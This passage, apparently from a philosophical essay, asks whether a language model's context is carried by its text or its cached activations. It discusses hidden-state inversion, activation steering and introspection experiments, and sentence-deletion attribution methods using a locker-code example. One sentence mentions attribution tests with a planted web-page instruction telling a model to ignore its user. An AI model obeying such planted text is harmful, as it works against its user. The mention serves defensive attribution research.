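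Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, which they defined with a distance threshold of 0.000001. They ran 100,000 prompts through several models, compared the last-token states in about five billion pairs and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the first layer was 0.001 apart, and the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision.

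The SipIt algorithm recovers the input text from the hidden states of one layer at every position. It works from left to right, using the tokens it has already recovered and trying candidates for the next one until the resulting state matches the recorded one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for an unguided search.

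The rebuild argument also works in reverse, because someone can throw away the text of an ordinary context and reconstruct it from the hidden states and the weights. If premise 3 made the text the vehicle, it would make the hidden states the vehicle too. The text keeps a practical advantage, since prefill is one quick calculation and inversion is a search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that, in general, injectivity guarantees a single right answer but computing it is difficult. SipIt also needs the state at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

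The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but a model's hidden states have limited precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state usually consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt adds about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a last state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no one will ever type. This limit doesn't apply to the states at every position taken together, because each new token adds another 65,536 bits.

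A bigger limitation is that the model may not respond to the differences that injectivity guarantees. Two contexts that differ only in the locker code give different states at every later position, but a difference of one part in a million may never affect an answer. Similarly, a number with enough decimal places could encode a whole contract, but storing that number would not by itself enable a system to answer questions about the contract.

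The theorem is still a problem for deletion. Every token is the last token of the text up to that point, so the final-layer state at "office" almost surely determines everything before it, including the code. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores them should treat them as the user's text for data protection.

Text and activations hold nearly the same amount of information, so the dispute over them is probably about format.

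### What makes information explicit

A phone book sorted by name contains the owner of every number, but it is arranged for looking up people, so finding who has a particular number would mean reading the whole book. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) ties explicitness to how readily a system can use the information, not how it looks to an observer. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes the prevailing distinction in psychology, where explicit knowledge is what a subject can put into words. That sense is of little help here, because a model can put the code into words whichever state carried it. The usability account also has critics. *Mental Explicitness* argues against both a procedural account of explicitness and the classical account from the computational theory of mind, and proposes a third.

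*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses cases where a system has information that it does not represent. For example, a repair program might check the capacitors only after finding that the power supply is sound. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although nothing in its memory states this. Similarly, a set of directions made up of left turns, right turns and houses to count can lead to Cummins's house if followed in the right town, but the directions don't contain his address, and nobody could work it out from them without a map.

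His third case separates a rule that a system represents from one that it merely executes. A chess program may contain an instruction to bring the queen out early and follow it in every game. Cummins denies that the program believes it should do so, because it cannot use the instruction in reasoning. It does represent the position of the pieces, though. For knowledge or belief, he requires a representation that exists in the system while it runs, can serve as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence.

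For a language model, explicit information in this sense should be locatable, separable from other information and immediately usable by the system. Text largely meets the first two conditions. Anyone can search for "The blue locker opens with code 4471" and delete it, though the deletion may not remove exactly one proposition. Text fails the third condition because the network cannot attend to a sentence until prefill has turned it into vectors. Cached activations meet the third condition because the next query can use them at once. Whether they meet the first two is unsettled, since the entries at the sentence's own positions are easy to find but the copies in later entries are not.

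The same fact can be implicit in one place and explicit in the other. Neither sentence in the example states that the code for the parcel's locker is 4471. If the model combines the two sentences during prefill, a cached vector contains a conclusion that the text only implies. If the model combines them only when it processes the question, the conclusion is implicit in the cache too.

Cummins also offers a way to explain why the two sides are talking about different things. When a general-purpose computer runs a chess program, the program's code is stored in a file. Cummins says the file is a representation for the interpreter, the separate software that reads and runs the code, and not for the chess program. By analogy, the characters of a prompt are a representation for the tokenizer, and the sentences in an agent's memory stream are a representation for the program that selects them. The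 network itself has only the vectors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about the agent and the argument from attention's claim about the network inside it can therefore both be true.

### The same text with different activations

When a model runs without intervention, the text and the activations never vary separately, so we cannot tell from its answers which of the two they depend on. Researchers can separate them with activation steering, which means adding a vector to the activations without changing any tokens. To inject the concept of bread, for example, they record the model's activations when it is about to talk about bread, subtract its average activations in other contexts, and add the difference to the activations at some layer while the model processes unrelated text.

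*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on Claude models. The experimenters gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but they wrote its reply themselves, using a random word. (This is called prefilling and is unrelated to the prefill pass.) They then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and it normally replied that the word was an accident. It could have reached that answer either by working out again from the text what it would have said or by using activations left over from the earlier turn.

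To find out, the experimenters injected the concept of the planted word into the activations at the earlier sentence. Over 50 pairs of sentence and word, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in some cases it made up a reason for having thought of it. As a control, they injected some other word's concept, which ruled out the intervention itself as the cause of the change. Injecting the right concept after the planted word, at the tokens of the question, had no similar effect. The tokens were the same in every condition, so the difference in answers must have come from the earlier activations.

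Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed only the cache. They kept the first exchange of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the same word for word, and added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model built the cache for that exchange. Then they removed the vector, asked whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes". With no further explanation, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the context also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

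The injection may simply have made the model more inclined to say yes. On factual questions with clear answers, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved by up to 25.8 points, which is close enough to the main effect to be a concern. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from asking the model which of nine concepts had been injected. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but it never identified cats or bread. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the yes-or-no question.

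Researchers disagree about how much of the injected content a model can identify. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the basic detection result in large open models and found that the models could often tell that something was odd but not what it was. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This weakens the idea that a model reads a particular thought from its cache. The objection applies less to the experiment with planted words, because its effect was meant to depend on the injected concept matching the word.

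*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examines how models distinguish their own text from text that someone else has inserted into their replies. Models are much less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own writing, and part of this depends on an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was. But when the experimenters asked a model whether someone had planted its reply, it used a different mechanism, which operates only just before the model answers. So the model does not seem to keep an ongoing judgement in its cache about whether it wrote the text. This fits with the planted-word result if the late mechanism uses the earlier activations, but neither experiment shows that it does.

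G. and Lindsey also found that after an open-ended question, trained assistants have largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of the reply. Planting a reply on a different topic makes them less certain about what comes next. No sentence in the context states this choice of topic. A defender of the text can correctly say that the tokens and weights still determine it, but anyone looking for the choice itself would have to look in the activations.

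These experiments show that premise 1 of the rebuild argument holds only if nobody interferes with the activations. When an experimenter edits the cache entries for a particular sentence, for example, the answer can match the edited activations rather than the text. The drawback is that injected vectors may put the model in a state it would never reach by reading.

### Contexts that no text produces

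Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a vector to an activation produced by a prompt almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. They prove this for random vectors and for the kind that researchers use in practice, the difference between two average activations. Their argument builds on injectivity. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt leads to one point in the space of possible activations, so nearly all points correspond to no prompt. An adversary could choose a vector that makes the steered state match some other prompt at one position, but the two would almost surely differ at the next token. When Mishra and colleagues applied SipIt to steered activations, it found no matching text.

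The conclusion that no prompt can reproduce steered behaviour goes beyond the theorems, which concern exact equality of internal states. Two different states can lead to the same answer. The prompt "Talk about bread" may well make a model talk about bread, just as an injected vector does.

Engineers also create contexts without text on purpose. In prompt tuning, they put a few trainable vectors in front of the user's tokens and adjust them by gradient descent until the model does a task well. In prefix tuning, they train keys and values directly and place them in the cache at each layer. A trained input vector corresponds to text only if it equals one of the vocabulary's embeddings. The model's behaviour depends on these vectors even though the tuned context contains no sentence to delete, so text cannot carry everything a model takes from its context. Someone who thinks text carries contextual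 information can limit the claim to contexts supplied in words, which include the locker example and most practical cases.

### Vehicles at different stages

Many engineers would say that the two views are compatible, because text carries the information while it is stored or sent, and activations carry it while the model processes it. For example, an agent's notes go from a file into the prompt, then into the cache, then into new tokens, and back into the file.

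This view accounts for most of the evidence. It explains why we can discard the cache between sessions without loss, and why the text makes no difference once prefill is over. It also predicts that, during a session, the answer depends on what the model will use next, which is the cache if the server still has it and the text if the server has to rebuild the cache. A sentence deleted only from the cache will therefore come back when the server reruns prefill on the original text.

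A drawback of this view is that it gives no single answer to whether a model's beliefs are separate, since a system could store its beliefs as discrete sentences but use them as an inseparable blend. Ramsey and colleagues held that common sense requires the states that cause behaviour to be discrete, and in a language model those states are the activations. A critic who finds that only the text is discrete could fairly say that folk psychology describes the text the model stores but not the processes that cause its behaviour.

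Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, and dispositional attitudes, which are mostly inactive but can become active, like a sleeping person's belief about the capital of France. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes are encoded in the activations and dispositional attitudes in the weights. (Cummins would object to the claim about dispositional attitudes if the weights only hold rules that the network executes.) The cached closing time fits neither description well. It is an activation, but like a dispositional belief, it does nothing until someone asks about the office. The context seems to need its own category, for states that last a session and are available throughout.

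### Where to look for attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. He would compute the list from the model's internal states and, where necessary, from facts about its environment. The model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers points out that it is often inaccurate about what led to an answer and leaves much out. He does not expect to find a sentence-like code inside the model. He argues that a system can have attitudes without an architecture built around them, and that describing its attitudes can be useful alongside describing its algorithms. On this view, as on Clark's, a model could have beliefs even if researchers found no separate state for each one.

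Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that the search for a model's beliefs should start with its behavior rather than its internal representations. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A probe may succeed by picking up a property that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Even a perfect probe would not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what we accept varies with the stakes. The only way to tell them apart is to vary the situation and watch what the system does.

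Suppose the model says 4471 when a customer asks idly, but asks for confirmation when a wrong code would lock the door for a day. It may merely have accepted the code. If so, examining the vector for "4471" in one context could not have revealed this. Friedman and Duede would still use mechanistic tools, but in a programme that starts with behaviour across many contexts.

Their warning applies to the claim that a direction in the cache is a belief about a locker. It applies less to the narrower question of which state carries the code, because behaviour alone cannot show whether the model is using a leftover trace in the cache or inferring the code from the remaining text.

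## Deleting a sentence from the text and running the model again

Deleting a sentence from the text and running prefill again is the simplest way to ensure that no trace of the sentence remains in the cache. If the model still answers correctly, it is using the remaining sentences or its weights.

### The procedure

The test uses the locker example with the red locker added:

> The parcel is in the blue locker. The blue locker opens with code 4471. The red locker opens with code 9902. The office closes at six.

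Suppose an experimenter wants the model to lose the code of the blue locker and nothing else. She chooses her questions and writes down what a careful reader would answer with and without the code sentence. She gives the model the full context and one question, records the probability of the correct answer, and starts afresh for the next question, because an answer left in the context could help with the one after it. Then she deletes the sentence, repeats the runs and compares. With invented numbers, the result might be:

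| Question | Answer | Full context | Code sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the code of the blue locker? | 4471 | 0.96 | under 0.001 |
| Which code opens the locker with the parcel? | 4471 | 0.93 | under 0.001 |
| Where is the parcel? | the blue locker | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| When does the office close? | six | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The question about the parcel's code needs both the deleted sentence and the parcel's location, so a careful reader would lose that answer too. The question about the parcel's location needs only another sentence, linked to the deleted one through the blue locker. If the probability of the correct location had fallen to 0.60, the model must have been using the code sentence to answer, perhaps as further evidence that there is a blue locker. An unaffected location answer is no evidence that the old cache stored the two facts separately, because the model built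 a new cache when it ran again.

The answer that replaces the lost one also matters. A careful reader of the shortened text would reply that it doesn't give the code. A model might answer 9902 instead, in which case it has lost one belief and gained a false one. The probability of 4471 would be close to zero in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

Asking the same questions with no context is a useful check, because if the model can already answer from its weights, deleting the sentence will change little. Arbitrary locker codes avoid this problem, which is one reason to test with them instead of capitals of countries.

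### Deleting, replacing or contradicting

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed sentences by dropping their tokens and joining the rest in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing an answer back to sentences in the context. They noted that they could have used a placeholder instead. Only deletion resembles Henry's case of simply forgetting. Replacing 4471 with another number swaps one belief for another, and adding "The blue locker does not open with code 4471" makes the model believe that 4471 is wrong.

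Contradicting a sentence also leaves the original in the context, so a model that still answers 4471 may have ignored the new sentence or treated the old one as more credible. Contradiction is a reasonable test of whether a model revises a belief, but not of whether it can lose one.

Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun in the remaining text with nothing to refer to, or make it refer to someone else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, and the model gets false information about John. Replacing the sentence with a harmless one about Charlie would preserve the reference but add a new claim. A visible gap such as "[removed]" adds no claim about Charlie, though it may make the model respond more hesitantly.

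Deleting smaller units makes this worse. Deleting only "blue" from the code sentence leaves "The locker opens with code 4471", a claim that the original text did not make. On a reading comprehension benchmark, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores predicted the effects of deletions less well for single words than for sentences. They suggest that this is because an answer depends on a larger number of words than of sentences, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

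### Leaving out each sentence in turn

Deleting every sentence in turn gives a score for each, which researchers call the leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it as

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response the model gave to the question $Q$ with the full context $C$, and $s_i$ is the sentence left out. The wording of $R$ stays fixed, so the score measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same response. In the table above, a drop from 0.96 to 0.001 gives the code sentence a score of $\ln 960\approx 6.9$ for the question about the code.

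A high score means that the sentence contributed to the response, whether or not it supports what the response says. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly as a result, that sentence scores high. Citations, by contrast, usually point to text that supports a claim, even if the model never used it.

Scoring $n$ sentences exactly takes $n+1$ runs. In the ContextCite experiments, the Wikipedia articles from the question-answering benchmark TyDi QA averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. Much of the research since 2024 has therefore focused on computing the scores with fewer runs.

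ContextCite repeatedly deletes a random selection of about half the sentences and records how probable the original response remains. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present, and each sentence's weight is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the data because a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences. As a result, 32 rounds of deletion are enough even for a context of 98 sentences. In tests with planted instructions, such as a line in a web page telling the model to ignore its user, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

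Liu and colleagues stay closer to exact leave-one-out and reduce the computation in other ways. They reuse the cache for everything before the deleted sentence, which should halve the computation and in practice made it 1.6 times faster. They delete whole paragraphs first, then delete single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. They also use a small model to score the response of a large one. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

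In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid most of the deletions by training a coefficient for each attention head that reflects how well the head's weights predict the effects of deletions. For a new response, they then need only the attention weights the model has already computed. They report that the resulting scores are about as reliable as those of methods that run many deletions per example. Plain averages of attention over all heads are less reliable and can be quite inaccurate for some models.

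Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that their algorithm estimates all leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is about 35, up to a constant factor, regardless of context length. The proof assumes that the response is stable, which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its dependence on the tokens shrink fast. The algorithm also needs a way to partly delete a token, which the experiments do by weakening attention to it to varying degrees. This differs from cutting the token out of the text, because a token usually still occupies a position even when the model cannot attend to it.

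Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods with actual deletions. The measure is a rank correlation: delete random sets of passages, and check whether the sum of the scores predicts which deletions hurt the response most. For Llama 3 8B the correlations were:

| Method | Basis of the score | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
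|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | linear fit to random deletions | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | approximate leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | guided search with leave-one-out-style scores | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style credit for single tokens | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite has an advantage on this test because its training objective is nearly the same as the test. Another measure is how far the response's log-probability falls after the top-scoring passage is deleted. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on that measure, because it picks the passage whose deletion causes the largest drop. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, beat ContextCite 99.8 to 61.7 with Qwen3 8B on TyDi QA. With Llama 3 8B it lost 38.9 to 64.2, presumably because its shortcuts often missed the most important passage.

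### Two sentences with the same content

Suppose the context again includes the note on the desk, so that both the code sentence (A) and the note (B) give the code as 4471. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 when it has both sentences, 0.94 when it has either one and 0.05 when it has neither. (The 0.05 is generous for a four-digit code but keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Leave-one-out gives sentences A and B a score of $0.95-0.94=0.01$ each, for a total of 0.02, but deleting both causes a drop of 0.90. An experimenter who pruned every sentence scoring below 0.05 would delete both and lose the answer.

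The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, treats the sentences as players who join one at a time and averages what each adds over all the possible orders. If A joins first, it adds $0.94-0.05=0.89$. If it joins after B, it adds 0.01. So

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.89)+\tfrac12(0.01)=0.45,$$

and B gets 0.45 as well. The two credits add up to the full 0.90, as Shapley values always do.

A linear fit also describes these numbers poorly. ContextCite fits the logit of the probability, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model of the probability itself could predict values below 0 or above 1. Fitting the four cases by ordinary least squares gives each sentence the same weight and predicts a probability of 0.17 with neither sentence, 0.80 with one and 0.99 with both. The true values are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.95. The fit overstates the effect of deleting one copy because it cannot represent that either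 copy is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this failure where many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking the fit on a few held-out deletions.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the sentences, and twenty sentences have 1,048,576 subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, which is when the division of credit matters. Interest in approximations has grown. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies the idea to crediting the sources behind answers from AI search engines, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses sentence-level values to decide which sentences to keep in a long prompt.

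Deleting A causes a drop of 0.01 if B is present and 0.89 if B is absent. Both are facts about the model, but their average, 0.45, hides them. It is an odd number to use for testing beliefs, because no deletion produces it. Adding a third copy would also cut A's credit to about 0.30 without changing anything the model believes.

Leave-one-out applies Clark's test to sentences, and it fails here for the reason Stich illustrated with Clouseau, who had two grounds for doubting the butler. Deleting one sentence correctly shows that the model still has its belief about the code. But two sentences support that belief, so the experimenter has to delete both together to remove it.

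### Sentences that work only together

Linked sentences produce the opposite error. Suppose a building has twenty floors and many lockers, and the context contains "The parcel is in the blue locker" and "The blue locker is on the third floor". With both sentences, the model correctly answers which floor the parcel is on with probability 0.95. If either is missing, it can only guess among the twenty floors, and the probability falls to 0.05.

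Leave-one-out now credits each sentence with 0.90, for a total of 1.80, which is twice the effect of deleting both. Shapley gives each 0.45, as it did for the duplicated code. So two copies of a fact and two halves of an inference get the same Shapley credit, although you can safely delete either copy but not either half.

To tell the cases apart, an experimenter can run all four combinations and calculate

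$$I=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing),$$

where $v$ is the probability of the right answer with the sentences in brackets present. For the duplicated code, $I=0.95-0.94-0.94+0.05=-0.88$. For the floor, it is $0.95-0.05-0.05+0.05=+0.90$. A negative value indicates that the sentences can stand in for each other, and a positive one that they need each other. Four runs per pair is cheap, but a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so in practice she would test only the pairs that share a subject.

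Trinh and colleagues draw the same distinction using accuracy instead of probability. They measure sufficiency by how much of the full context's benefit the model recovers when it keeps only the top-ranked passages, and necessity by how much of that benefit it loses when those passages are removed. Either copy of the code would score 0.99 for sufficiency and 0.01 for necessity, while either half of the floor inference would score 0 for sufficiency and 1 for necessity.

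Their results suggest that real contexts often behave like the duplicated code. On their cybersecurity questions, each with six relevant passages, Qwen3 32B recovered the whole benefit of the context (1.00) from TracLLM's top three passages alone, but lost only 0.44 of it when they were removed. It recovered 0.57 from ContextCite's top passage alone and lost 0.07 when that passage was removed. On HotpotQA, however, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one by one. Such a high correlation would be unlikely if paragraphs often stated the decisive fact twice, and encyclopedia paragraphs seldom do.

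Linked sentences are less of a problem for testing whether a model has separate beliefs than they appear from the scores. If the experimenter asks only which floor the parcel is on, the two facts look inseparable, because the answer depends on both and deleting either sentence destroys it. If she also asks where the parcel is and where the blue locker is, she should find that the model has lost one of these facts and kept the other.

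### Facts the weights already hold

The second copy of a fact may also be in the weights, where deleting text cannot remove it. Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave the models questions with passages from that collection, along with passages from a collection the models had never seen, and compared the scores before and after the extra training.

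The importance rankings changed a good deal after the model was retrained. Agreement between the old and new rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which score passages by the probability of the response, gave lower scores after retraining. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to label each passage as coming from familiar or unfamiliar text, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

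They count this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports the answer can look irrelevant. A reader who followed the scores might throw away the passage needed to check the answer. Two years earlier, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had described the same behaviour as unintuitive but consistent with their aim of finding out what the context contributed. Both seem right about their own question. If deleting a passage changes nothing because the model already knew its content, the low score accurately measures the effect of the deletion but doesn't show whether the passage supports the answer.

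Deleting text and running the model again may not accurately show what the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. Where either would have been enough, the probe attributed the answer to the context in 87.1% of cases. If the probe is right, the model usually reads the answer from the passage in such cases, but would give the same answer from its weights if the passage were missing. Deletion would then show no contribution from a passage the model had used. Like any probe, this one may respond to something that merely accompanies the use of context, although it attributed 92% of answers to the weights when the passage was irrelevant.

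### Deleting from the model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context like any other text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call tracing an answer back to this reasoning "thought attribution." Suppose a model reads the locker text and a question about the parcel, then writes, "The parcel is in the blue locker. Its code is 4471. So the user needs 4471." An experimenter wants to know what happens without the sentence "Its code is 4471."

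She can delete that sentence and keep the rest of the reasoning. The number still appears in the last sentence, so the answer hardly changes. *ContextCite* gives a similar example in which a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we keep the first statement fixed when we score the context's contribution to the age, the context may appear to contribute nothing, since the model can work out the age from the birth year it has just written.

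*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the record of everything an AI agent has done and read before a given action. It averages the change in log-probability over the action's tokens, so that a long action does not get a high score just for its length. It also compares leave-one-out with an incremental method, which measures the effect of each step when it first appears. The two methods can disagree about repeated content. In the example with two statements of the code, the incremental method would give the earlier one 0.89 and the later one 0.01, while leave-one-out gives both 0.01.

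The alternative is to cut the reasoning at the deleted sentence and let the model write the rest again. This is closer to asking what the model would have thought without that step, but the model may simply write the step again, because the locker text that led to it is still there. Suppose it does so with probability $r$, that the answer is right with probability 0.95 when the step is present and 0.10 when it is absent. The measured drop is then

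$$(1-r)(0.95-0.10).$$

With $r=0.9$ it is 0.085, so a step that makes a difference of 0.85 looks as if it barely mattered.

The model may write the deleted content again when it continues the text. The experimenter can handle this by resampling, which means having the model continue from the same point many times. She checks each continuation for the deleted content, cuts and resamples again wherever it returns, and counts how often she has to do so. *Thought Branches* (2025), which argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, uses this method to measure how resilient sentences are. Senthooran Rajamanoharan proposed the method. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies the related question of which reasoning steps matter. A step's importance and resilience need not go together, though they can. For example, a remark about the weather may never return and make no difference to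 the answer, while the code may return nearly every time and decide it.

Resampling until the deleted content does not reappear can select unusual continuations. With $r=0.9$, only one continuation in ten lacks the code, probably for a reason. The model may have misread the question or settled on the red locker. A comparison based on those continuations measures the effect of the missing step together with the effect of whatever led the model to omit it, so selection makes the intervention fat-handed. The experimenter can reduce the problem by also deleting the code sentence from the locker text, since the model then has nothing to rebuild the step from.

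Deleting a reasoning step and running the model again changes the test, because the deletion removes a conclusion but leaves its premises, and a competent reasoner should reach the conclusion again. Someone who forgot that his phone was unplugged but could see the loose cable would believe it again within seconds, and we wouldn't conclude that his beliefs were not separate. The return of deleted content is evidence against discrete beliefs only if nothing left in the context or the weights supports that content. After a full recomputation, the model could recover such content only by a lucky guess.

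A belief that the model infers is therefore hard to remove on its own. To make the model lose for good the belief that 4471 opens the parcel's locker, the experimenter has to delete either the parcel's location or the blue locker's code, and either deletion also removes a second belief. The text gives no reason to delete one rather than the other, and a person who learned that 4471 did not open the parcel's locker would face the same choice. The closing time and the red locker's code can each be deleted without removing another fact, because no other answer depends on them.

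## Telling lost content apart from distraction, position and length

Suppose the experimenter deletes "The red locker opens with code 9902", a sentence on which no other answer depends, and the model then gives the wrong closing time. This error isn't enough to conclude that the model held the two facts as a single state, because the deletion also shortened the context, moved later text and may have removed a distractor, which is text that is irrelevant to the question but can change the answer. Any of these changes could have caused the error.

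When a model scores lower on a shortened context, the effect of lost content can be mistaken for an effect of length. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) cut the same test contexts to a quarter of their length in two ways. One method removed text from the middle regardless of content, and the other removed only text irrelevant to the question. On BABILong, which scatters short facts about people and objects through long stretches of book prose, GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 on the full contexts, 0.31 after the first kind of cut and 0.95 after the second. The first method kept all the facts in fewer than 1% of the samples, so the fall to 0.31 reflects lost content.

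Cutting only irrelevant text helped the weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.33 to 0.43, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Deciding which text is irrelevant is also hard. On a test of reproducing one reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 lower after the cut, even though that reply and the request before it were kept. Arjmandi attributes the loss to links between turns of the conversation that the definition of relevant text did not cover.

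### Irrelevant text

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that irrelevant context lowers a model's accuracy. Its benchmark, GSM-IC, adds one irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem.

Later studies show that some kinds of distractor reduce performance far more than others. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared clean prompts with prompts that included random documents, random chat history or "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble the relevant ones but don't help. Average declines ranged from about 9% to nearly 80%, and hard negatives did the most damage to most models. Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the best on clean prompts, was also vulnerable. By contrast, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction, and most of the open models it tested stayed accurate with 32 extra rules. Some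 made no errors with 128, though the accuracy of one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fell to 0.65 with 64.

Stronger models look almost immune until someone checks individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the pseudo-words and 20 with them, spread over ten different strings. The models used no reasoning or as little as their settings allowed. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points. To see what the average hid, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang took the change $\Delta_i$ in the share of correct answers on each question $i$ and defined instability as

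$$\mathcal I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,$$

so that a gain on one question cannot cancel a loss on another. A model that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 on one question and rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on another has an average change of zero and an instability of 0.3.

Chance produces some instability even when the added text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without pseudo-words, and subtracted it. GPT-5.5's remaining instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points, depending on the benchmark. On the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, GPT-5.5 lost up to 12 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost up to 53. The affected questions differed from model to model. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly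 predicted how far its accuracy would move, but not in which direction.

Pseudo-words don't state anything, so no belief about the subject of a question could have depended on them. If they can still change an answer, then one changed answer after a deletion is weak evidence that two beliefs were connected. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, and stronger models have been released since.

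In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of distraction inside five small open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, even though the added sentence suggests no other capital. The irrelevant sentence left their measure of how strongly the vectors at "Germany" supported facts about Germany practically unchanged.

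The damage appeared at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Certain attention heads shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less from the question. A head that gives 0.25 of its weight to the irrelevant sentence has only 0.75 left for everything else. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten such heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text. Across four further tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The block added no information, so the models must already have had the information behind the recovered answers.

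A second intervention replaced the vector at the last token with the one from a run without the distractor, and it recovered 98%. This is weaker evidence of what the distracted model still held, because the replacement vector may itself contain the answer. The Germany example also concerns knowledge stored in the weights, but in two of the four tasks the evidence was in the context, and blocking the heads recovered 49% and 63% of the loss.

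### Where the fact stands

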